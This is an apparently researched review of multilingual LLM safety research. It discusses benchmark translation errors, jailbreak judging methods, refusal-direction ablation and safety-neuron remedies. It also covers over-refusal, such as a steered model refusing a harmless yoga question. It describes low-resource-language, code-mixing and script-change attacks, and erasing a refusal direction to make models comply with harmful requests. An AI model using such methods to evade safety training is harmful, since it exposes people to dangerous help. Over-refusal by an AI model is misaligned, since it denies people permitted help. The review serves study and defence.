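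Neither argument is conclusive. An awkward translation could make a request vaguer and easier to deflect, which would make English look like the least safe language. The same loss of force could also affect model families differently. Grok's non-reasoning versions gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English prompts, so they had much more room to improve than a model that already refused nearly everything.

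A test on a second collection, XSafety, gives partial support. As before, 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. But eight fewer of them were Grok configurations, and eight GPT configurations were new to the group. Six of the ten languages were also new. Whether a configuration does worst in English therefore seems to depend on the prompts and the languages compared, as well as on the model.

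Zhang and colleagues put weight on XSafety because, they say, its makers used Google Translate, whereas MultiJail had native translators. Other papers differ on both points. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety, mentions professional translators. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes machine translation followed by two rounds of professional proofreading, which is consistent with both accounts. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiJail as machine-translated. XSafety's makers also removed sentences tied to Chinese culture from their source material, which suggests that at least some of it was originally in Chinese. If so, XSafety's results are better evidence against an English-authorship effect than Zhang and colleagues claim, since they describe both collections as written in English.

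### Mistranslated prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared τ with automatic measures of translation quality to see how much of it translation explains. Better translations were associated with slightly smaller gaps (rank correlation of about −0.10). Squaring this correlation gives the 1% of the variation in τ that they attribute to translation quality. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 pairs of prompts, and their ratings had a correlation with τ of only −0.01.

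A correlation this low can hide serious errors if they are rare. The native speakers found 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and noticed problems in another 66, so about 11% had a notable fault. Poor translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Six of the 50 rated pairs with the largest gaps were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

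The automatic measures are also unreliable, which would weaken any correlation with τ. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese.

The worst translation errors removed the harm from the request. In one Bengali prompt, "drugs" became "medicine". In a Chinese prompt, slang for drugging someone's drink was translated as stealing the drink. An idiom for starting a car without its key became "warm a car" in Bengali, and only 43% of the answers to that version were counted as safe. If the models explained how to warm up a car, the test was wrong to count those answers as unsafe.

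This last prompt disproportionately affects another finding. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical kinds of harm, such as theft and weapons, and link this to earlier evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. Theft has the highest average τ among the 100 largest gaps, at 4.0, but at least seven of its 18 entries are versions of the car prompt. Without those seven, the average falls to 2.1, about the same as for discrimination. Mistranslation may not fully explain the gaps even for this prompt. Its Thai version is not among the six severe mistranslations and still has a τ of 7.9, so the idiom may cause problems even in an acceptable translation.

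Some prompts are hard to transfer even when translated well. Native speakers examined 30 pairs with a perfect translation and a very large gap, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Several referred to American institutions, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the request sounded less threatening, less specific or differently formal in the other language. These figures would be more informative if the speakers had also examined well-translated pairs with ordinary gaps, where mismatches might be just as common.

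Some MultiJail prompts are not clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless based on their wording. One of them asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing such a question is over-refusal, but it counts as safe here.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether τ rises when a translation takes more tokens than the English prompt, and found almost no correlation (0.011). This is evidence against one way long words could cause failures on particular prompts. It is only weak evidence about whether splitting words into many tokens makes a model less safe across a whole language, because an effect on every prompt would show up in γ rather than τ.

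The estimates of τ are stable, with values from two halves of the data correlating at 0.90. Including τ also improved predictions of answers withheld at random. With τ, the formula had a 94% chance of ranking a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one, compared with 89% without it. When the researchers withheld an entire language, the figure was 87.5% either way, because τ can't be estimated for a language without data. For an untested language, the method can therefore predict which models and prompts are generally risky, but not which prompts will go wrong in that language in particular.

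All 16 models were closed commercial systems, many of them small or fast versions, so the results may not hold for open models. No one has yet explained what happens inside the models that fail most in English.

### What counts as a successful attack

The choice of judge can change a result more than the choice of language. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. For one attack, they translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and translated the answers back into English. They then applied three judging methods.

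| Success of low-resource-language attacks | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Trained classifier | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions | 2% | 6% | 0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two methods and the least successful under the last.

Keyword matching looks for stock refusal phrases and counts an answer as a success if it finds none. The classifier had learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers, and gives each answer a risk score. StrongREJECT is a published scoring scheme that gives every refusal a zero. It rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific they are (s) and how convincing (c), and combines the two:

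score = (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7. Nonsense gets the lowest rating on both and scores zero, the same as a refusal.

Many of the translated requests drew empty answers like these. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated the foreign text as something to translate. The classifier counted 40 of 50 answers as successes. These appear to be the same 50 answers and, if so, at least 21 of the 40 successes only repeated the request.

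The next table shows what the different rules do with the same answer. Its last column uses the scale of Zhang and colleagues.

| Answer | Keyword matching | StrongREJECT | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a listed phrase | Attack failed | Attack failed | Safe |
| Refusal in other words | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Safe |
| Request repeated, or garbled text | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Left out |
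| Detailed harmful answer | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Unsafe |

These rules can create a gap between languages or remove one. For example, 100 prompts in English might draw 10 harmful answers and 90 refusals that each contain a listed phrase. In another language, the same prompts might also draw 10 harmful answers, but only 50 such refusals and 40 pieces of garbled text. The English rate is 10% under every rule. In the other language, the rate is 50% with keyword matching, 10% with StrongREJECT, and about 17% (10 out of 60) when garbled answers are left out.

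Nguyen and colleagues also kept the best result from four languages for each request, so one wrongly accepted answer is enough to make the request count as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts half of all garbled answers, and the mistakes are independent, a request with four garbled answers has a 94% chance of counting as a success.

The StrongREJECT method was not always the strictest. On an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, it counted 37% of cases as successes, while the classifier counted none. The researchers had no independent labels for measuring each method's errors, but their reading of Vicuna's answers shows that keyword matching and the classifier were badly wrong about translation for that model.

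The audit doesn't overturn the 79% figure that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023. The audit used much smaller models, which probably understood far less Zulu or Guarani, and the earlier study labeled unclear answers separately.

An answer can also be fluent, relevant and wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) check each step of an answer against web sources and assess whether the steps would work in the order given. On three of four public benchmarks, they found that between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers previously counted as successful jailbreaks were invalid. Even this method accepted as successful jailbreaks 42% of 154 answers in which models had deliberately given false information instead of refusing, while five other judging methods accepted between 57% and 96%.

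The distinction Wu and colleagues draw could matter a great deal when comparing languages, though they didn't make such a comparison themselves. A model that knows a language poorly is likely to make more factual mistakes in it. A judge that ignores correctness will then overstate the practical danger in that language, while one that requires correctness may hide that the model complied. The choice depends on whether the tester wants to know how often safety training fails or how much usable harmful information gets out.

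### Scoring answers in other languages

Translating every answer into English lets a tester use one English-language judge for all languages, but it adds translation errors to those already in the prompts. A translated refusal may not match any of the listed stock phrases, in which case it counts as a successful attack. A detailed answer may become garbled and score low on specificity or persuasiveness. A good translation system can also turn broken sentences into fluent English, making a confused answer look competent. Translation errors could explain some of the StrongREJECT method's near-zero rates, though the 31 answers that merely repeated the request suggest that most of the failure happened before the answers were translated.

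Reading the answers in the original language avoids this problem only if the judge is about equally good in each language. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments with those of two human evaluators on 30 answers per language. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.96 in English, but 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese and 0.74 in Javanese. Few of the answers were unsafe, so one or two disagreements could lower kappa considerably.

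The judge agreed perfectly with the human evaluators in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. But native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages. In Swahili, the judge therefore agreed with people who had read a machine translation, and they might all have missed something that a Swahili speaker would notice.

Results also vary between good judges. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised the share of answers judged unsafe from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 28.8% to 32.7% for a Grok model. A three-point difference between languages is hard to interpret when changing the judge can shift the results by as much.

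### Translated, adapted and local prompts

Researchers can build a multilingual test by translating one set of prompts, adapting it to each culture, or collecting new prompts in each place. The choice determines which comparisons are possible.

| Prompts | What stays the same across languages | What the design loses |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | The request, if the translation is right | Local harms; references may make little sense abroad |
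| Adapted | The kind of harm, and roughly the intent | A word-for-word match; the new version may be more or less harmful |
| Local | At most the broad category of harm | Matching prompts, so differences in rates may come from the content |

*All Languages Matter* acknowledges that the translated sentences in XSafety may not represent harm in other cultures. LinguaSafe combines all three designs in about 45,000 items and 12 languages, including Hungarian, Malay and Bengali. For the adapted part, Ning and colleagues had a language model translate an English prompt, check the result against requirements such as keeping the harmful intent, and revise it if it scored too low. People then reviewed the result. In samples, translation by a language model alone left errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. The full process reduced this to 12% and 3%. Even after this process,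 a Bengali set can contain four times as many errors as a Malay one, which could by itself produce a gap between the two languages' results.

For the local part, the researchers gathered harmful text from forums and social media, some of it with the help of native speakers, and filtered it with two guard models. The collected text adds expressions that a translator would never produce. But if the guard models detect harm less well in some languages, the kinds of text that pass the filter will differ between languages.

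LinguaSafe's results show how hard such a mixture is to interpret. A higher vulnerability score means less safe behaviour. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 16.2 in Czech and 30.5 in Hungarian, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0, 14.5 and 28.3. Hungarian's agglutinative grammar may not explain its high scores, because both models also did much worse in Chinese (27.6 and 23.5) than in English, and Chinese words hardly inflect at all. The Hungarian and Chinese items may be harder or more often harmful. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the locally written prompts have no counterparts in the other languages, so nobody can check this by comparing responses to the same request.

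*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses more local content. It has separate tests for ten country-language pairs, including Spain with Spanish, Türkiye with Turkish and India with Hindi. Half of each test's 450 jailbreak prompts concern 25 kinds of harm that are the same everywhere, such as phone scams, with local details added. The other half concern 25 kinds specific to the country, such as fraud involving South Korea's system of large housing deposits. Language models generated the prompts in the local language, and two native speakers per country chose the best ones. The prompts therefore fit their setting but may still sound machine-written.

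The benchmark reports irrelevant and incoherent answers separately from refusals. Such answers were very rare for ten large international models but common for many of 27 models built for particular countries. The table shows five of those models.

| Model and language | Attack succeeded | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM, French | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Teuken-7B, German | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
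| Kumru-2B, Turkish | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2-17B, Hindi | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B, Hindi | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

The two Hindi models received the same prompts. Param2 looks safer than Sarvam by ASR alone, but it almost never refused. Among relevant answers, 89% of Param2's were unsafe, compared with 35% of Sarvam's. Choi and colleagues call this pattern "comprehension-masked safety". Across the 27 models, ASR and the rate of irrelevant answers had a correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because one answer can't count toward both rates. Of the seven local models with an ASR below 35%, three refused more often than they gave irrelevant answers, so not every low ASR is misleading.

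Comparing countries is harder because the requests and the difficulty of the attacks differ from one country to the next. The ten large models had an average ASR of 34.5% on the American prompts, 39.1% on the Turkish ones, 48.3% on the Spanish ones and 57.0% on those for the United Arab Emirates. Turkish had a lower rate than Spanish even though it builds much longer words, but the gap may not be due to grammar. The researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. If those models were easier to fool in one language, weaker attacks would have passed the selection there, making the test in that language milder. People checked the judge's verdicts for seven of the ten countries, but not for Türkiye.

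General skill in a language doesn't explain the differences either. Models with higher scores on a multilingual knowledge test tended to have a lower ASR, with a correlation of −0.47. Once Choi and colleagues removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation was −0.03.

*BabelSafe* (2026) takes its categories of harm from 17 regional regulatory sources, which makes a test even more specific to its region and makes rates even harder to compare across languages.

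One part of XL-SafetyBench keeps the content fixed while changing the language. It tests whether a model notices a local taboo in an ordinary request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. For seven countries, Choi and colleagues gave the models these scenarios in both the local language and English. On average, the models noticed the problem in about 47.5% of cases in either language, but the effect of language varied by country. They did better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, by up to 6.3 points, and better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, by up to 4.2 points. There is no such comparison for the jailbreak rates, so the difference between the Turkish and Spanish rates could come from the language, the country or the prompts.

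## Why a harmful request may not trigger refusal in another language

Llama-3.1-8B was far less safe in Bengali than in English on plain requests, and a few bad translations or misjudged answers can't explain so large a gap. To refuse a request, a model must represent it as harmful, and that representation must activate refusal. If either step fails, the model answers. Researchers can't tell which step failed by counting unsafe answers, so they examine the model's internal activations.

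### A direction for refusal

As a model reads a request, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so it marks a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, has one direction in its activation space that largely controls refusal.

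"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes an experiment in which researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions through each model and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the resulting direction that best controlled refusal on other instructions. When they erased this direction from the models' activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

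*Minionese* uses a slightly different definition, which compares English requests that the model refused with those it answered:

r = (m_refused − m_answered) ÷ ‖m_refused − m_answered‖

Here m_refused and m_answered are the two average activations, and dividing by the length of their difference gives r a length of 1. The projection r · h measures how far a new request's activation h lies along this direction. In this simplified picture, the model refuses when r · h exceeds a threshold τ. The two definitions should give similar directions for a model that refuses most harmful English requests and answers most harmless ones.

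Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for refused English requests and (1, 1) for answered ones. Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). A request at (4, 5) has a projection onto r of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The table uses a threshold of 4 and adds two invented languages.

| Request | Activation | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
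| English, harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4 | Refused |
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answered |
| Language A, harmful | (5, 0) | 3.0 | Answered |
| Language A, harmless | (1, 3) | 3.0 | Answered |
| Language B, harmful | (2, 2) | 2.8 | Answered |
| Language B, harmless | (2, 2) | 2.8 | Answered |

In language A, the model encodes the difference between the harmful and harmless requests, and they are as far apart as in English. But that difference is at right angles to the refusal direction r, so the harmful request stays below the refusal threshold. In language B, the model doesn't encode the difference at all.

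A developer might try to fix this by adding 2r to every activation, which raises every projection by 2. The model would then refuse the harmful requests in both languages, but it would also refuse harmless requests in the other language. It would still answer the harmless request in English, whose projection would be only 3.4. A test that used only harmful requests, or only English, would therefore miss the new refusals of harmless requests.

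### One direction, but weaker separation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the English refusal direction also controls refusal in other languages. They used Google Translate to put harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages. Erasing the English direction made models from several families answer most harmful requests in every language. Erasing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had about the same effect, with models answering around 90% or more of harmful requests.

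If languages share the same refusal direction, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some of them. Wang and colleagues point to weaker separation between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, which they measure with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be the average distance from its activation to those of other requests of the same kind, and b the average distance to those of the other kind. The score is (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b, averaged over all requests. It approaches 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and 0 when they overlap.

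| Llama-3.1-8B | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

English has the best separation in all three models with reported scores. But the silhouette score doesn't predict how the other languages rank on refusal. Yoruba has better separation than German on Llama, yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score. Alternatively, Yoruba may resemble language A. The score counts distance in every direction, including those that don't affect refusal.

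A further experiment gives stronger evidence that position matters. The researchers calculated the average difference between harmful requests that a model answered and those it refused. Adding this difference to refused requests made the model answer 20% to 70% of them, while subtracting it from answered requests made the model refuse nearly all of them.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

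| | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English direction erased | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian direction erased | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir direction erased | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik direction erased | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| English direction added | – | 1% | 41% | 43% |

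The English and Belarusian directions affect refusal in nearly every case, while the Bashkir direction has a much weaker effect. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because erasing the Tajik direction raised the share of requests answered by 28 percentage points in English and 47 in Belarusian.

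The weak Bashkir result may partly reflect a lack of data, because the method keeps only harmful requests that the model leans towards refusing, and few Bashkir requests would qualify. The choice of layer also matters. Ivanova took the directions from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were more similar around layers 35 to 40.

Adding the English direction roughly halved the share of harmful requests answered in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova reports no figure for harmless requests, so the model may also have refused more of those, as happened in the invented languages.

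Both studies count an answer as compliance if a classifier called WildGuard does not label it a refusal, so harmless and off-target replies also count. For Belarusian, Ivanova reports a compliance rate of 24.7% and a separate attack success rate of 16%, so about a third of the unrefused answers were not successful attacks. That share could be larger in a language the model knows less well.

### How refusal falls across resource tiers

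*Minionese* covers more languages and examines which of the two steps fails. The researchers had a language model write a harmless counterpart to each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench by replacing the harmful phrase. Reviewers checked that each pair had similar structure and length. Google Translate then produced versions in 17 other languages.

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1: most training text | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
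| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4: least training text | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. On translated requests, Llama's average failure rate rose from about 8% in tier 1 to over 70% in tiers 3 and 4. Its rate reached 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. In tier 4, the average failure rate was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya.

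Failure rates vary widely within a tier. In tier 3, Llama failed on only 15% of the Hindi requests, while Qwen failed on 96% of the Swahili requests and Aya on 95%. The figures reported for Aya are also hard to reconcile, with 95% of its tier 4 results in a "comply" category but an average failure rate of about 35%.

In one of three alterations to the requests, the researchers translated only the phrase that made a request harmful and left the rest in English. This produced fairly high failure rates in every tier. For Llama, the rate was 82% with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu. The researchers think mixing languages disrupts the model's identification of the language, but they did not test this.

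Sending requests through the translator three times raised Aya's failure rate in Korean from 14% to 51%. The researchers suggest that the new wording makes harm harder to detect. The repeated translation may also have made some requests less harmful.

The third change, writing a request in a different alphabet, gave the most extreme results. Llama failed on 99% of the Korean requests written in Latin letters. Failure rates for several languages that already use the Latin alphabet dropped to zero, and the researchers conclude that the effect depends on script. But converting Scottish Gaelic to Latin letters should change little except its accents, yet Qwen's failure rate fell from 90% to 0%, so a processing fault seems more likely than a sudden return of refusal.

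The definition of a successful attack weakens all these results. As in the two earlier studies, it included any answer that WildGuard did not classify as a refusal. A filter for incoherent answers ran first, but it kept any answer that was at least 20 characters long, consisted mostly of valid characters, and was identified by a program with modest confidence as English or the target language. An answer that only translated the request back into English, as most of Vicuna's did in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, would pass the filter and count as a successful attack.

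Human reviewers agreed with WildGuard on every answer in a sample. This supports its refusal labels, but not the assumption that every answer that isn't a refusal is harmful. The rates for tier 4, where misunderstanding is most likely, are therefore best read as the share of requests that a model did not refuse.

### Whether the model detects the harm

The researchers trained probes to test whether the models represented the requests as harmful. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and these were trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in a given language. The researchers evaluated the probes using AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

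For languages in tiers 1 to 3, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. The activations therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in tier 3, even though the model usually failed to refuse the harmful ones. The probes did worse in tier 4, and for Yoruba and Zulu they performed close to chance in the late layers.

The researchers conclude that refusal fails in two ways. In tier 3 languages, the model encodes the harm, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak, as in language A. In the weakest tier 4 languages, the representation of harm itself breaks down, as in language B. Swahili fits the first pattern best, because the probes could still detect the harm but harmful and harmless requests barely differed along the main refusal direction.

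However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples in each language, and the two requests in a pair differed mainly in the harmful phrase. The probe could have learned which words appear in harmful requests without detecting anything that the model treats as harm. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A causal test would change the harm signal inside the model as it processes a Swahili request and check whether the model then refuses.

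The paper's own classification also makes the difference between the tiers less clear. It sorts each language and layer by whether the harm signal, the refusal signal, or both were weak. Both were weak in most cases, and no case combined a strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal. In tier 3, then, the harm signal may be readable but still weaker than in English.

For tier 4, harmful and harmless requests hardly differ along the refusal direction, which the researchers cite as further evidence that harm signals are lost. But the same is true in both invented languages, including the one that encodes harm well, so only the probes can distinguish the two failures. Even the probe results for Yoruba and Zulu are not conclusive. Wang and colleagues found that refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike across languages around layer 12 of 32. If the model largely decides whether to refuse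 around that layer, the loss of information in the late layers cannot explain the failure.

The researchers also measured the angle between the directions that encode harm in English and in each other language. It was 40° to 65° in tier 1 and nearly 90° in tier 4. These angles are hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are usually within about 2° of 90°, and a probe trained on only 770 requests is very noisy. Two probes trained on separate halves of the English data might also point in quite different directions, and comparing them would show how much of the angle comes from language.

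If detecting harm activates refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. Qwen showed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.53 across languages, but the results for Aya and Llama fit the explanation poorly, with correlations of −0.79 and −0.68.

All three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, refused harmful prompts about as often in the African languages of *TukaBench* as in English. The probes also do not show why a harm signal is weak. Possible causes include scarce training text and a tokeniser that breaks words into uninformative pieces.

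### Remedies as tests of the explanation

If other languages depend on a refusal mechanism that developed mainly in English, strengthening their connection to it should make models safer in those languages, perhaps even in languages left out of the training. Three recent methods allow a partial test of this.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, identified "safety neurons" in a model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. These neurons strongly affected the output on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Switching off only the safety neurons that each language shared with English raised attack success outside English by 6 to 12 percentage points, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Switching off all the safety neurons raised attack success by 26 to 37 points, averaged over all languages including English. The shared neurons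 therefore seem to account for only part of a model's safety, although the researchers describe the two collapses as comparable.

They then trained only the English safety neurons, using 802 harmful requests with safe answers and translations of both. To test transfer, they left one language out of training at a time. When they left out Bengali, attack success in Bengali on Llama-3.1-8B still fell from 66% to 13% on one set of prompts and from 73% to 15% on another.

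This is good evidence that safety training carries over, but weaker evidence that the chosen neurons are responsible. Training the chosen neurons reduced Llama's average attack success on AdvBench from 30.2% to 0.2%, but training an equal number of random neurons on the same data reduced it to 5.2%, so most of the improvement came from the multilingual data. Training on English data alone reduced Llama's rate to 7.2% but raised Gemma's from 7.8% to 42.9%. A shared mechanism evidently doesn't guarantee that safety training in English will carry over to other languages.

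*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more likely a model was to produce a safe answer than an unsafe one for each request, adjusting for length. The average gap for Llama was 1.58 in English but 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. The paper's training method pushes the gap in each language towards the model's English gap while keeping its internal representation of English nearly unchanged.

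Training Llama to match its English preference gap between safe and harmful answers in other languages, with 100 examples per language, reduced its average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%. In Swahili the rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, whereas a standard preference method trained on the same data left it at 37.1%. Using the Bengali gap as the target instead raised the average to 58.2%. The English preference is therefore a useful signal for other languages. But the model was trained on every language in which it was tested, so these results don't show that the improvement transfers to a new one. The gap also compares answers, not requests, so it can't be used to tell whether the model had failed to detect the harm in a request.

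Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, searched for safety neurons separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. They looked in the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. The safety neurons common to all six languages made up only 0.12% to 0.15% of the neurons examined. Switching them off raised average attack success from 16.4% to 69.1% on Qwen3-8B and from 26.5% to 71.6% on Llama, while switching off random neurons had little effect. However, the selection favoured neurons that reacted strongly to harmful requests, so switching them off probably disturbed the model more than switching off random ones.

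The researchers also averaged the activity of these neurons during safe refusals in English and Chinese, then added that average while the model processed other languages. The attack success rate fell from 20.2% to 12.0% on Qwen and from 36.0% to 30.7% on Llama. The smaller effect on Llama suggests that restoring a refusal signal fixes only part of the problem.

Finally, the models were fine-tuned so that changes could act only through the shared neurons. Attacks on Llama then succeeded 5.3% of the time, and using an equally large set of neurons chosen from English worked nearly as well, at 6.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning was slightly safer, at 4.7%, but it lowered Llama's score on a multilingual maths test from 47.0% to 38.1%. When the changes were confined to the shared neurons, the score was 46.1%. Choosing the neurons carefully seems to matter more for preserving other abilities than for safety.

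The table compares the three methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The languages and prompts differ, so the rates do not rank the methods.

| Method | Languages tested | Attack success | Evidence on over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | Thai, Afrikaans, Korean, Nepali and Bengali, each left out of training in turn | 31% → 6% and 41% → 10% on two prompt sets | A few English examples |
| Zhao and colleagues | English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, all used in training | 32% → 6% | No rate in the main results |
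| Xie and colleagues | Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, left out of the search for neurons | 19% → 5% | Not measured |

None of these results shows how much the methods increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In examples from Zhang, Xie and colleagues, the trained model answered a request for a "chocolate bomb" dessert, but a handful of English prompts can't show how it treats harmless requests in Bengali. All three studies tested general knowledge and mathematics and found little or no loss. Such questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so a model could do well on them and still refuse to explain a medicine's side effects.

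The two neuron-based methods carry the greatest risk of making a model refuse harmless requests, because they fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with safe answers, without harmless requests to balance them. The model could fit that training data by refusing more requests of every kind. *Minionese* pairs its harmful requests with harmless ones in all 18 languages, so testing on the harmless ones would be a good way to check for this.

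## Whether rich morphology itself weakens safeguards

A model might also miss the harm in a request because its tokeniser splits the important words into unfamiliar pieces. Richly inflected languages would then be at a disadvantage even with plenty of training text. The argument is that inflection gives a word many forms, so most of them are rare; that tokenisers cut rare forms into more pieces; that safety training included few of those pieces; and that models therefore refuse harmful requests less reliably. Counting words and tokens is enough to check the early steps. There is much less evidence for the later ones, which concern what models do with the pieces.

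### From one verb to hundreds of forms

The English verb *understand* has four forms: *understand*, *understands*, *understood* and *understanding*. The Portuguese *entender* has 52 different spellings, 46 from its sixty personal forms and six from one more imperative, the gerund and four participles. The Turkish *anlamak* has no obvious total, because its suffixes combine so freely.

| English | Portuguese | Turkish |
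|---|---|---|
| I understand | entendo | anlıyorum |
| we understood | entendemos | anladık |
| if we understand | se entendermos | anlarsak |
| we couldn't understand | não conseguimos entender | anlayamadık |
| from the things we were able to understand | das coisas que conseguimos entender | anlayabildiklerimizden |

*வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)* (Raja, 2026) divides the last Turkish word into six morphemes: "understand", "be able", a suffix that turns the verb into a noun, a plural, "our" and "from". A speaker can drop "be able", make the verb negative, use the singular, and choose among six possessors and six cases. This one pattern therefore allows 288 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 6), though some are spelled the same.

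If a collection of text contained each verb 1,000 times, spread evenly over these forms, each English form would occur 250 times, each Portuguese form about 19 times and each of the 288 Turkish forms three or four times. In real text, though, a few forms account for most uses, and requests for instructions tend to rely on common ones, such as the infinitive in *como entender*, "how to understand". A verb can have dozens of rare forms that hardly ever appear in a harmful request.

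Tamil, which is also agglutinative, has many rare words. Raja counted 1.85 million different words among the 30.5 million in Tamil Wikipedia, and 61% of the different words occurred only once. Inflection explains only part of this, because some of these single-use words are names and technical terms, and large English collections also contain many words that occur once.

### How much depends on the tokeniser

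A tokeniser might store *entender* as a single token but split *entendêssemos*, as in "if we understood". It is very unlikely to store *anlayabildiklerimizden* whole. But the number of tokens depends on much more than grammar. The table shows tokens per word from Raja's compilation, in which the Turkish figures are estimates drawn from other publications.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Best published tokeniser |
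|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Turkish | about 2.5 | about 1.8 | about 1.8 |
| Hindi | 2.67 | 1.65 | 1.40 |
| Tamil | 12.39 | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Malayalam | 16.26 | 3.52 | 2.85 |

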